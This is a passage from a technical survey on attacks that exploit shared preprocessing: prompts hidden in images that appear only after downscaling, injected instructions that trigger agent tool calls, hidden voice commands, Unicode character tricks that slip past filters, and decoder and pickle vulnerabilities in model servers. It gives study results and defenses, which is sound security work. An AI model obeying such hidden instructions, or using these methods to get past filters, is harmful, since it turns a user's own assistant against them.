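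A small difference in alignment is enough to defeat the attack. Blackening the second, third, sixth and seventh pixels in the previous section's row of eight made OpenCV's bilinear method return 0 for both new pixels. TensorFlow 1.14's version reads only the first and fifth pixels at this ratio, so it would return the original 200 for both, and the hidden content would not appear.

One image therefore works on products that use the same algorithm, implementation and output size, but its hidden instructions may not appear on others. The 2019 fingerprinting of four cloud services found a similar pattern, since all four used the same library but had several input sizes among them. The technique works on many more products than any single image does. Trail of Bits released a tool called Anamorpher that generates images for all three algorithms and accepts custom algorithms, so an attacker who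 has identified a product's settings has little left to do.

Four of the six products were ways of reaching Gemini models, and a fifth was another Google product, so the list is less varied than it looks. The attack may have worked across these products because they shared resizing code, a model that readily follows text in images, or both. The demonstration cannot show which, and it gives working examples but no success rates.

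### Measuring the attack

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, tried to automate the attack with feedback from the target. Their program adds random noise to a large image, submits it, scores the model's reply and adjusts the noise, for up to 50 rounds. The score rewards success and high confidence and penalizes visible change. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 images, a simple search that kept only improvements succeeded in 87 of 100 trials. A genetic algorithm, which combines the best candidates from each round, succeeded in 91. The abstract instead reports 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks without feedback.

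These numbers are weak evidence about hidden instructions. The success rates equal the rates at which the model gave an unintended classification or response, and changing an answer is much easier than making a model read and obey a particular sentence. The query counts are also hard to reconcile with the number of rounds, because the method needs a reply from the model in every round, yet the simpler search averaged 23.4 rounds per success and only 12.47 queries per trial.

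Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible but report no test with human viewers. Their average distances correspond to peak signal-to-noise ratios of about 21 and 23 decibels, which fall between Quiring and colleagues' thresholds for a failed disguise and a strong match.

A more careful study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues), followed in November 2026. It used an image generator to paint textured scenes, such as woven fabric or dense foliage, around the shapes of letters. The texture obscures the letters at 512 by 512 pixels. Shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 averages much of the texture away, making the words readable.

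To train the generator, the researchers kept only images with text that Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, missed at full size but read once the image was shrunk. They repeated this for three rounds. They fixed the 300 test images, made from 30 instructions and 10 types of scene, before showing any to four closed models. An attack succeeded only if the model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it in the smaller version. The baseline in the table is QR-Monster, an existing generator that can also embed text in scenes. It was the strongest alternative they tested.

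| Success rate (%) | Baseline, 64 × 64 | New method, 64 × 64 | New method, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.33 | 60.33 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.33 | 57.67 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.67 | 62.67 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.00 | 54.33 | 7.0 |
| Average | 41.08 | 58.75 | 17.68 |

The average fell further to 6.85% at 224 by 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336 by 336. The attack therefore mainly threatens systems that shrink images severely, for example to make thumbnails. The test also favored the attacker in one respect, because the prompt asked each model what text, words or messages it could see. The full-size condition measured what a model could read, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that a person would miss the words.

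Trail of Bits changed the exact pixels that one implementation weights most heavily. Zhao and colleagues instead used large shapes that survive almost any kind of averaging, so their attacker doesn't need to fingerprint the resizing code, and one image can work on systems that resize differently. But their attack works only when the system shrinks the image much more than the Trail of Bits attack requires.

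### Reading an instruction and acting on it

Zhao and colleagues also placed their images on web pages and had two web agents visit the pages. A web agent is a model that operates a browser on a user's behalf. The pages contained ordinary buttons and buttons the attacker controlled. The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first.

| Agent and images | Read the hidden text (%) | Read it and acted on it (%) | Share of readers that acted (%) |
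|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | 37.33 | 2.33 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, new method | 67.67 | 4.00 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, baseline | 12.67 | 1.00 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, new method | 30.33 | 3.67 | 12.1 |

The new images made the text much easier to read, but Gemini was no more likely to act on what it had read. The harmful action rates correspond to 12 and 11 cases out of 300, too few to say confidently how much the method improved on the baseline.

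An agent may read a hidden instruction without carrying it out. It already has a task from its user and may follow that instead. It also needs a tool that can do the damage and permission to use it. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason: models may have had less training in following instructions in images, and may treat such text as part of a document. A tool call also has to be exact, since one misspelled function name can make it fail.

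Their experiments used visible text without any resizing, which tests only whether a model follows an injected instruction once it can read it. They asked models questions about scanned documents and tried to trigger an unrelated tool call with a line of text at the top of the page. Plain-language instructions rarely worked. They then asked the model to begin its answer with a prewritten output, and had another model revise the wording after each failure, for up to 1,600 queries per task.

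| Tool calls triggered (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language instruction | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Optimized wording | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Optimized wording, smallest text | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| Optimized wording, faintest text | 0 | 0 | 77 |

The low rate of harmful action in the web-agent study therefore should not reassure developers much, because its instructions had not gone through a search of this kind. The last two rows are more encouraging for Claude and GPT. To make text hidden through resizing larger or bolder, an attacker must alter more of the full-size picture, so a model that ignores small or faint text is harder to attack unnoticed. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed small or faint text almost as often as clear text. If earlier versions behaved similarly, this may help explain why Trail of Bits had so much success with Gemini products.

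Hidden requests are also easier to carry out when they fit the user's task. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a PDF of an algebra quiz and asked for complete worked answers. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge, but the text that software extracts from the file included another problem. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Text extraction, rather than resizing, exposed the model to the hidden problem in this case. Solving an algebra problem is harmless, but an attacker could try to disguise a harmful request as part of the assignment.

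### Remedies for the image

Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid downscaling and limit the dimensions of uploads. The user and the model then receive the same pixels, so neither kind of attack can use downscaling to hide content from the user. However, an ordinary phone photograph is often too large, so users would have to shrink it themselves. If they do so with a vulnerable program, the hidden text appears in the shrunken image, where they at least have a chance to notice it.

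The company advises against simply looking for the least vulnerable resizing algorithm. This differs from the advice of Quiring and colleagues, who found area scaling very hard to attack. Both can be right because area scaling blocks attacks that depend on a few heavily weighted pixels but doesn't stop attacks that use large shapes. When Zhao and colleagues tested simple defenses on 100 of their own images, area scaling reduced the success rate only from 68% to 67%. Median filtering and blurring each also reduced it to 67%, random masking left it at 68%, and JPEG compression followed by area scaling raised it to 69%.

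When downscaling is necessary, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the image the model receives, including in command-line programs. Anyone who looked at that image would have seen the calendar attack. This preview helps less with a web agent, which may process hundreds of images while its user is doing something else.

ScaleGuard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues designed, automates this comparison. It reads the text in the image at 512 by 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, one for each combination of three sizes (256, 128 and 64) and three resizing methods (area, bicubic and Lanczos). It rejects the image if words that are missing at full size appear consistently in the smaller versions.

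The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on one group of images and tested it on another. Against attackers who did not know about it, ScaleGuard cut the success rate on 70 attack images from 61.4% to 24.3%. They then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining on images that had evaded it. On 40 new images, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. Retraining helped the attacker avoid detection, as the share of attack images that ScaleGuard rejected fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. But the images made after retraining worked less often even without ScaleGuard. One round is a mild test, and a persistent attacker might do better.

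ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the main test, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be around 4%, which would be a nuisance for a service with millions of uploads. Each image also needs ten passes through a model. The tests covered only images with large hidden shapes. An image that Trail of Bits crafted for one exact output size might reveal nothing in any of the nine versions, so a service would be wise to add the version its own model receives.

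### Remedies for the action

Trail of Bits considers the strongest defense to be limiting what a model can do. Text inside an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. This protection works regardless of how the text got there and does not require anyone to detect it, but it depends on users reading the requests they approve. In a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the researchers also pointed to the action selector pattern, which limits the model to choosing from a fixed set of actions.

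In June 2025, the company Tracebit reported a different data-leaking flaw in Gemini CLI. According to SC Media, Google then told researchers and users that its security model centered on sandboxing, or running the program in an isolated environment. Tracebit noted that the program ran without a sandbox by default. A sandbox on the user's computer would probably not have stopped the calendar theft, because Zapier can read a calendar and send email from its own servers.

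Gemini CLI has since added more relevant controls. According to the documentation page *Trusted Folders*, the program requests confirmation before every tool call in a folder the user has marked as untrusted, and does not connect to tool servers there, but the feature is disabled by default. In April 2026, Google fixed a severe flaw in automated workflows by requiring explicit trust before the program reads a folder's configuration files (The Hacker News, 2026). Neither control inspects images, so neither protects a user who opens a crafted image in a trusted folder with confirmations for Zapier still switched off.

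Attacks through images continued in 2026. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) describes one that could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. Some newer models resist injection much better. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in July 2026 and reported that none of 720 attempts had succeeded, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The test used 72 scenarios of prompt injection in general, with at most ten attempts per scenario for each model. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, allowed up to 1,600 queries per task, and their successful attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds of 32 attempts each.

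## Speech and text systems that share acoustic features or character encoding

Speech recognizers, like image classifiers, discard much of their input before the model receives it, and many speech recognizers use the same procedure to do this. An attacker can distort a spoken command so that people hear noise while the model receives nearly the same numbers as it would from the undistorted command. In text systems, two passages that look identical on a screen can reach the model as different character codes.

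### From sound to features

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second. A recognizer first filters out frequencies above the range of the human voice, then cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, or 320 measurements. A Fourier transform describes each frame as a sum of waves, with a complex number a + bi for each frequency. The recognizer keeps the magnitude √(a² + b²), the strength of that frequency, and discards the phase, the point in its cycle where the wave starts.

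The software then groups the frequencies into bands on the mel scale and takes the logarithm of each band's energy. The mel scale imitates human hearing by separating low pitches more finely than high ones. Many recognizers apply one more transform to the log energies and keep a short list of numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognizer, skips this transform and uses the log energies directly.

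Very different sounds can produce the same features. The values 3 + 4i and 5 + 0i both have magnitude 5, so changing one into the other makes no difference once only the magnitudes are kept. Reversing a frame also preserves every magnitude. For example, the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 both give magnitudes of 10, 2.8, 2 and 2.8. But people notice when many short pieces of a recording are reversed, because the jagged joins sound like noise.

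### Commands that sound like noise

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) uses four kinds of distortion. Time-domain inversion reverses short stretches of the recording. Random phase generation gives each frequency a new phase but keeps its magnitude. High-frequency addition masks the voice with tones that the recognizer's filter removes. Time scaling speeds the recording up until the recognizer can barely process it correctly.

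These methods do not achieve the exact match p(A) = T that image resizing allows. The reversed stretches were often only 1 to 3 milliseconds long, so reversing them somewhat changed the magnitudes of a whole 20-millisecond frame. Time scaling changes the features outright and relies on the recognizer's tolerance for fast speech.

The researchers tested ten speech recognizers and two systems that identify speakers by voice. Seven of the twelve were proprietary: transcription services from Google, Microsoft's Bing, IBM, Houndify and Wit.ai, and two speaker-recognition services on Microsoft Azure. For each phrase, a program produced versions with different amounts of distortion and submitted them to the target. For every model, it found a working version of every phrase tested. Attacking the proprietary services took fewer than ten queries, and generating a recording took a fraction of a second.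 The speaker-recognition services still attributed the distorted audio to the original speaker, so checking the voice would not stop an attacker who had a suitable recording of the owner.

The attack also worked over the air. The researchers played their most distorted recordings through a loudspeaker one foot from a microphone and sent the captured audio to seven recognizers. Google and Bing transcribed all four test phrases, Houndify and IBM three, and Wit.ai two. Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed all 15 recordings it received. A version of the open-source recognizer Kaldi failed on the most distorted recordings but transcribed less distorted ones. The researchers suspected that its training data contained too little noise.

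The researchers chose the worst-sounding recordings themselves and cited studies of hearing, but did not test whether listeners could understand the commands. They selected the recordings separately for each recognizer, so the experiment shows that one method works on many systems, but not that one recording does.

### Whether the shared features explain the transfer

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a later survey by some of the same researchers, tested attacks that use a recognizer's gradients to make it output a phrase of the attacker's choice. The researchers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech with the same data and settings but different random starting points, then nine more with the same starting point. From 98 ordinary recordings, they made 17,243 adversarial examples with one method and 239,968 with another. None transferred between copies, even those with the same starting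 point. The researchers attribute this to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out training.

All these copies computed the same features from the same sound, so shared features alone do not make attacks transfer. The gradient attacks exploited learned weights, which differed from copy to copy. The 2019 distortions, which exploited what feature extraction discards, worked on recognizers with quite different models. This supports the view that transfer depends on whether systems share the part an attack exploits.

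The comparison somewhat favors the distortions, because they only had to leave a spoken command recognizable, while the gradient attacks had to make a recognizer output words that nobody had spoken. Recognizers learn to handle noise and fast speech, and this may explain part of the 2019 success. Kaldi had trouble with the noisiest recordings, which suggests that the model mattered too. When the attacks in the survey had an easier target, namely the recognizer's own second-choice transcription, 6.5% of the lightly distorted examples and 40% of the heavily distorted ones did transfer.

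Testing the 2019 distortions on recognizers that take the raw waveform would better separate the two explanations. DeepSpeech is not a clear test. The 2019 study classed it as having no separate feature extraction but also described its input as a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is over time and would already lack the phase.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) disputes the survey's conclusion that gradient attacks "almost universally fail to transfer". The team built attacks on an early version of DeepSpeech, simulating random noise so that the hidden phrase would survive small changes. Five of their ten phrases transferred to Microsoft's speech service. For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 recordings worked on Microsoft's service but none worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech, so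 similarity between the models cannot explain the result.

Chen and colleagues used a looser definition of success, which required only that the phrase appear among Microsoft's five most likely transcriptions. Their changes were also loud, only about 4 to 12 decibels quieter than the original music. They argue that earlier attacks failed because the features of the target phrase were too weak. Strengthening those features may bring the recording closer to actual speech, which any good recognizer would transcribe.

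A follow-up study suggests that the standard features can hinder gradient attacks, so the same preprocessing may expose recognizers to one kind of attack and help protect them from another. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) identified six factors that affect whether targeted attacks transfer, including the MFCC step and vocabulary size. They suggest that designers in other fields could use these findings to make attacks transfer less often.

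### Systems built on Whisper and other public models

Many newer speech systems share learned weights as well as a feature calculation, because their developers start from a public recognizer and either fine-tune it for their own language or connect its encoder to a language model.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives sound through an encoder from Whisper-large-v3. They looked for one added sound δ that would work on any recording x. If x* is a synthetic voice speaking the attacker's phrase, the problem is

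minimize the average over x of 1 − cos(e(p(x + δ)), e(p(x*))), with |δ| ≤ 0.02 at every measurement.

The cosine compares the two encodings frame by frame and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The calculation uses only the encoder's gradients and nothing from the language model. On three collections of recordings not used to build the attack, Qwen2-Audio transcribed the audio as exactly the target phrase in an average of 92.6% of cases for "unlock the door" and 91.5% for "I will delete your data". The wake phrase "Hey Qwen" worked 72.8% of the time, counting common misspellings. Random noise of the same size never worked.

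Ziv and colleagues argue that the attack endangers other products that use the same encoder, but they tested only Qwen2-Audio and counted transcriptions rather than actions. Other products may also have fine-tuned the encoder.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, measured how much fine-tuning protects a model. They built attacks on four public models, including two versions of Whisper, and tested them on copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The attacker never queried the fine-tuned model, and the added noise was at least 27 decibels below the speech, or at most about one five-hundredth of its power. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

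Increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of Polish speech reduced the error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. Ordinary training for a new language evidently did not change the models enough to break an inherited attack. The 2020 survey had already suggested that attacks might pass from a pre-trained recognizer to its fine-tuned versions. Its only evidence was an earlier attack that had transferred from Kaldi to the Chinese company iFlytek's system, which may have been using a fine-tuned Kaldi model.

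The attacks on fine-tuned models only had to ruin the transcription. They do not show that an attacker could make these systems output a chosen command, which was the goal of the attacks in the survey.

Nafez and colleagues also developed a defense that fine-tunes the model on attacks built against its public base model. It also trains the model to encode an attacked recording much as the base model encodes the clean one. Some training attacks combine gradients from the base model and the model being trained, to prepare the latter for adaptive attackers. The table gives word error rates for Polish. MMS is another public speech model that covers more than 1,000 languages. In the last row, the attacker has trained a surrogate with the same defense on different data.

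| Word error rate (%) | Whisper-medium | wav2vec 2.0 | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no attack | 9.6 | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, attack from base model | 86.7 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Standard adversarial training, attack from base model | 44.0 | 33.7 | 28.7 |
| New defense, attack from base model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 17.2 |
| New defense, adaptive attacker | 44.1 | 40.7 | 37.2 |

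The defense greatly reduces the advantage that a public base model gives an attacker. It slightly reduces accuracy on clean recordings, where the average error rate rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. An adaptive attacker can still cause errors in about two of every five words.

Attacks are usually much weaker against a model that did not inherit the same weights. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), none of four attack methods built on recognizers of a different design raised Whisper-small's word error rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points from its normal 4%. One possible reason is that Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time and the attacks altered only 3, so the model could still use the clean speech on either side. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that process video and sound together. An attack on VideoLLaMA2's audio encoder had a weaker effect on the encoders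 of three other such models.

Better methods can overcome some of this difference. *Watch What You Pretrain For* describes a 2022 attack whose chosen phrases transferred between recognizers pretrained on unlabeled speech. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a learned description of the speech and used a vocoder, a network that generates sound, to turn it back into audio. Attacks built on Whisper-small produced word error rates of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT, a model with a different design. Ordinary attacks on the waveform often had little effect on the last two. However, the vocoder attack limits the size of changes to the learned description rather than to the sound itself, so the comparison does not control for how much the sound audibly changes.

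### Text that looks the same but has different codes

Computers store text as numbers, and nearly all current software uses the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns. Unicode covers most of the world's writing systems, so it contains many characters that look alike. The Latin letter "a" is number 97, while a Cyrillic letter with the same shape is number 1072. Other characters are invisible, such as the zero-width space, which marks a place where a line may break.

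In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used Unicode features to attack language-processing systems in four ways. An attacker can insert invisible characters or replace letters with look-alikes. Direction controls, which Unicode provides for mixing languages such as Arabic and English, can make characters appear in a different order from the one in which they are stored. Deletion characters can hide a letter from display while leaving it in the stored text.

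Boucher and colleagues found that three changes to a text's character encoding made most of the models they tested useless. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, and they required no assumptions about the model behind a service.

The errors usually begin in the tokenizer, which splits text into words and word fragments that the model can process. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that a tokenizer may have no entry for an altered word and replace it with an "unknown" symbol, or it may split the word into the wrong fragments. In that study, the attacker tried to hide evidence from a fact-checking system. The search for effective changes often selected names and main verbs, so the system lost the words that linked the evidence to the claim.

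Criminals had already used the technique against ordinary software. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign in which attackers put zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get them past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

In these text attacks, two texts look the same to people but reach the model as different inputs, so p(A) ≠ p(B), whereas in the image attacks preprocessing makes two visibly different pictures identical, so p(A) = p(B). The encoding standard and the display software make the texts look the same to every reader whose screen shows the characters in the usual way. Whether the model makes a mistake depends on its tokenizer and training.

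Byte-level tokenizers, which many current language models use, can represent any Unicode character, so they don't need an "unknown" symbol. A zero-width space in the middle of a word becomes three extra bytes and may split the word into unusual fragments. A large model may still recover the intended word from these fragments and the context, while a simpler filter in front of it fails to find a match. An attacker can then get a banned request past the filter to a model that can still interpret it. Results from 2021 are therefore a poor guide to how often current models fail. Developers can test their own systems with garak, a security scanner for language models that generates prompts with all four kinds of change.

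### Normalizing the input

A developer can switch to another resizing library or train a different encoder, but cannot avoid Unicode. A service with its own character codes would still have to convert every message, web page and document from Unicode, including any look-alike characters they contain. Unicode also allows attacks outside AI. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson used text-direction control characters to write programs that human reviewers read in one order and compilers process in another.

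Developers can normalize text by converting different versions of the same visible text to a single form. If a function n gives n(A) = n(B) whenever A and B look the same, any model placed after n gives the same answer for both. Knowing n doesn't help an adaptive attacker unless n misses some invisible difference. Boucher and colleagues conclude that language systems need to clean their input carefully, as conventional software does.

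Unicode's own normalization forms do only part of this work. The broadest, NFKC, for example, converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, but it keeps Latin and Cyrillic letters separate and leaves zero-width spaces in place. A developer also has to remove invisible characters, match look-alikes, apply deletions and put the text in the order readers see.

Each of these steps can damage legitimate text. Persian and several Indian languages use invisible characters to control how letters join, and some emoji need them too. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would corrupt Russian. A service can reduce the damage by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, although this misses words made entirely of look-alikes. It should also send the same normalized text to its filters and its model, because an attacker can exploit a difference between what the two receive.

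## Software flaws in shared media decoders and copied server code

All the attacks described so far work on software that runs as its developers intended. The code that receives files and messages can also contain ordinary programming errors, and the worst of these let an attacker run commands on the machine. Such an attack succeeds during preprocessing, before the encoder or the final model runs, so the same faulty decoder can expose products with entirely different models.

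### A faulty image decoder inside Pillow

Much of the software that opens WebP images relies on one free library, libwebp. In September 2023, its developers fixed a memory error that attackers were already exploiting. Snyk's *Heap-based Buffer Overflow Affecting pillow package, versions [,10.0.1)* (2023) explains that the library accepted compression codes of up to 15 bits, but one of its tables was sized only for 8-bit lookups. A crafted image could therefore make the library write past the end of the table.

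The flaw reached AI systems through Pillow, the image library that PyTorch uses. Python packages usually come as wheels, which install without compiling, so any code they need in another language must be included ready-built. Pillow's wheels contained their own copy of libwebp, so updating the operating system's copy did not change Pillow's. Ecosyste.ms' *Bundled libwebp in Pillow vulnerable* rates the severity as high and counts 4,378 packages and 88,899 code repositories that depend on Pillow.

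Snyk published its first advisory on September 12, and three days later Pillow's *10.0.1 (2023-09-15)* (2023) announced new wheels with the repaired libwebp. The official Python advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023), followed on September 20 and lists every version of Pillow before 10.0.1 as affected. Pillow's release did not fix other packages that bundled their own copies of libwebp. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Webp package* (2023), the smaller package pywebp had bundled the same faulty library and needed a separate release. Snyk was still adding affected libraries to its advisory on September 28.

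### From a video link to control of a server

vLLM is a widely used open-source program that runs language models on servers. In February 2026 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that combined errors in two of the libraries it uses to read pictures and video. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as affected.

When vLLM received an invalid image, it sent the user an error message from Pillow that contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses to make memory errors harder to exploit, and the leak reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about 8. The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a video library that vLLM used through OpenCV, whose decoder for JPEG 2000 images could write outside its allotted memory. An attacker who combined the two flaws could take over the server by sending it a link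 to a crafted video.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that vLLM does not require authentication by default, so anyone who could reach the server could try the attack. Only servers running a model that accepts video were exposed.

The danger of the FFmpeg error depended heavily on the program using it. Red Hat's *Bug 2394075 (CVE-2025-9951)* (2025) rates the error by itself as medium, which alone would have given developers little reason to hurry. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the vLLM flaw as critical, at 9.8 on a standard scale of 0 to 10, because vLLM fetches and decodes the video automatically, without a login or any action by a person.

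MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) dates the FFmpeg error's public disclosure to September 9, 2025, and lists versions before 8.0 as affected. The vLLM advisory came nearly five months later. Fixes reached other distributors at very different times, as Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) and LinuxSecurity's *openSUSE ffmpeg-4 Important Security Update Advisory 2026-20855-1* (2026) show.

| Date | State of the repair |
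|---|---|
| September 9, 2025 | FFmpeg error becomes public |
| October 21, 2025 | Ubuntu has repaired release 24.04, but not 25.10, and has declined to repair 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04 because the change is too intrusive |
| February 2, 2026 | vLLM's maintainers disclose the combined flaw, repaired in version 0.14.1 |
| June 2, 2026 | openSUSE, another version of Linux, repairs its older FFmpeg package |
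| June 29, 2026 | Red Hat adds three more update notices for the vLLM flaw |

Part of the delay comes from the number of layers a fix must pass through. Red Hat's *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support* says that vLLM had replaced its previous video library with OpenCV, so Red Hat began building its own OpenCV with FFmpeg included. An FFmpeg fix then had to go through Red Hat's builds before it reached customers.

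The build instructions for OpenCV's standard Python packages had specified FFmpeg 8.0.1 since January 6, 2026, but according to a bug report on GitHub, the packages released on February 5 still contained FFmpeg 5.1. The report suggests that the build system had reused an old stored image. Security scanners found 14 known flaws in the bundled FFmpeg. Developers who installed the newest OpenCV therefore got a version of FFmpeg that MITRE lists as affected.

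Unstructured, a document-processing project, removed all 14 flaws by replacing these packages with a version of OpenCV built without FFmpeg. This is a good option for a service that does not accept video, since attackers cannot exploit a decoder that is not installed.

### One unsafe pattern in several model servers

Large language models often run on several machines at once, which must exchange messages. Many servers send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ and encode them with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickle can run code contained in the data while it rebuilds an object. This is acceptable between trusted programs, but if a server accepts messages without checking the sender, anyone who can send it a message can run commands on it.

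Oligo Security found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in other model servers. It named the pattern ShadowMQ in a report that The Hacker News (2025) covered in November 2025. The table follows Oligo's account, except for vLLM, where the maintainers' record differs.

| Server | Date of response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a data format that cannot run code |
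| vLLM | May 2025 | Left the old engine unrepaired; the new default engine is unaffected |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that messages come from a trusted sender |
| Modular Max | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | No complete fix by November 2025 | Incomplete changes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No fix by November 2025 | None |

Meta took about a month to fix the flaw after Oligo notified it in September 2024, according to Shweta Sharma. That repair did not help the other projects, which had to find and fix the problem in their own code seven or eight months later.

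The evidence for copying is strongest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also traced Modular's code to vLLM and SGLang. It found a nearly identical pattern in Nvidia's server but did not identify a copied file. Nvidia's developers may have made the same mistake independently, because ZeroMQ's Python interface has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle in one step. If so, the shared part was a convenient but unsafe library function, much like a resizing default that skips pixels.

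OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), which carries the maintainers' description, scores the vLLM flaw 8.0, or high, and states that the maintainers decided not to fix it, whereas Oligo describes it as critical and fixed. A fix would have required extensive changes to an engine that had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The maintainers advised anyone still using that engine across several machines to keep it on a secure network. They did not expect many users to have this setup, and an attacker would first have to take over the main machine or redirect traffic inside the network.

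A related flaw in vLLM was easier for attackers to reach. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025), vLLM's connection to the Mooncake system also used pickle over unprotected ZeroMQ messages, and it accepted them on every network the machine was connected to. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw, which scored 9.8.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. This doesn't establish how many servers ran the vulnerable code, because many other programs use ZeroMQ and a server can use it safely.

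### How far one fix reaches

These flaws have a definite fix, which attacks on model behavior usually lack. Once libwebp allocates enough memory for its table, a file can no longer cause a write past the table's end, even if the attacker has read the repaired code. The fix requires no retraining and does not change the model's accuracy, and a developer can verify it by checking a version number. By contrast, the best defense for the fine-tuned speech models only weakened an adaptive attack.

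Shared code can help defenders as well as attackers. If a thousand products load the same copy of a library, or update it automatically from the same place, one repair protects them all. A thousand different decoders would probably contain many more flaws in total, and fewer people would be looking for most of them. But this advantage depends on each product receiving the repaired code.

Bundled copies of a library make its flaws harder to detect and repair. Larson (2025), in *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, installed Pillow and ran two common security scanners, OSV-Scanner and Syft. Both detected Pillow but none of the libraries inside it. Larson also examined the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and found that at least 212 bundled system libraries. The compression library zlib was in 47 of them, so a zlib fix would need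 at least 47 more releases to reach all their users.

Scanners' failure to detect bundled libraries matters most when nobody has published an advisory for the package that contains them. Since September 20, 2023, a scanner has been able to flag an old version of Pillow by its version number, without detecting the copy of libwebp inside. A package that includes a faulty library but has no advisory of its own can pass the same scan.

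Larson's remedy is to include in each package a list of its components, called a software bill of materials. When he rebuilt Pillow with such a list, the scanner detected the bundled libraries. Python adopted a standard for these lists, PEP 770, in April 2025. Larson reported in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that the main tools for building wheels supported the standard and that more than 300 projects were already shipping the lists. Developers can use a list to see what needs updating, but the package's maintainers still have to release a repaired version.

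Many developers also keep old versions on purpose. They pin a package, telling the installer to use one exact version, so that an update cannot unexpectedly break their product. Download counts give a rough idea of the effect. In late 2026, the last quarter covered by pepy.tech's *pillow*, version 8.3.2 of Pillow still accounted for 15.2 million downloads, or 0.9% of the total, three years after the libwebp repair. Another 5.9% were of versions too rare to be listed separately, so the share of downloads with the faulty libwebp was between 0.9% and 6.8%.

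This is a good result for a single fix, but downloads are an imperfect measure of running systems. Automated tests may download the same version thousands of times, while a server set up in 2022 and never updated does not appear. OpenCV users were slower to update. pepy.tech's *opencv-python-headless* shows 52.3% of recent downloads on the newest version and 21.0% on 4.11.0.86, two minor versions older.

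Telling everyone to stop pinning would create another danger, because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions of popular packages. In 2026 this happened to LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, reported 119,000 compromised downloads before the package index, PyPI, quarantined LiteLLM, and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned. After the attack, PyPI (2026) advised application developers to use lock files, which record the exact version of every package.

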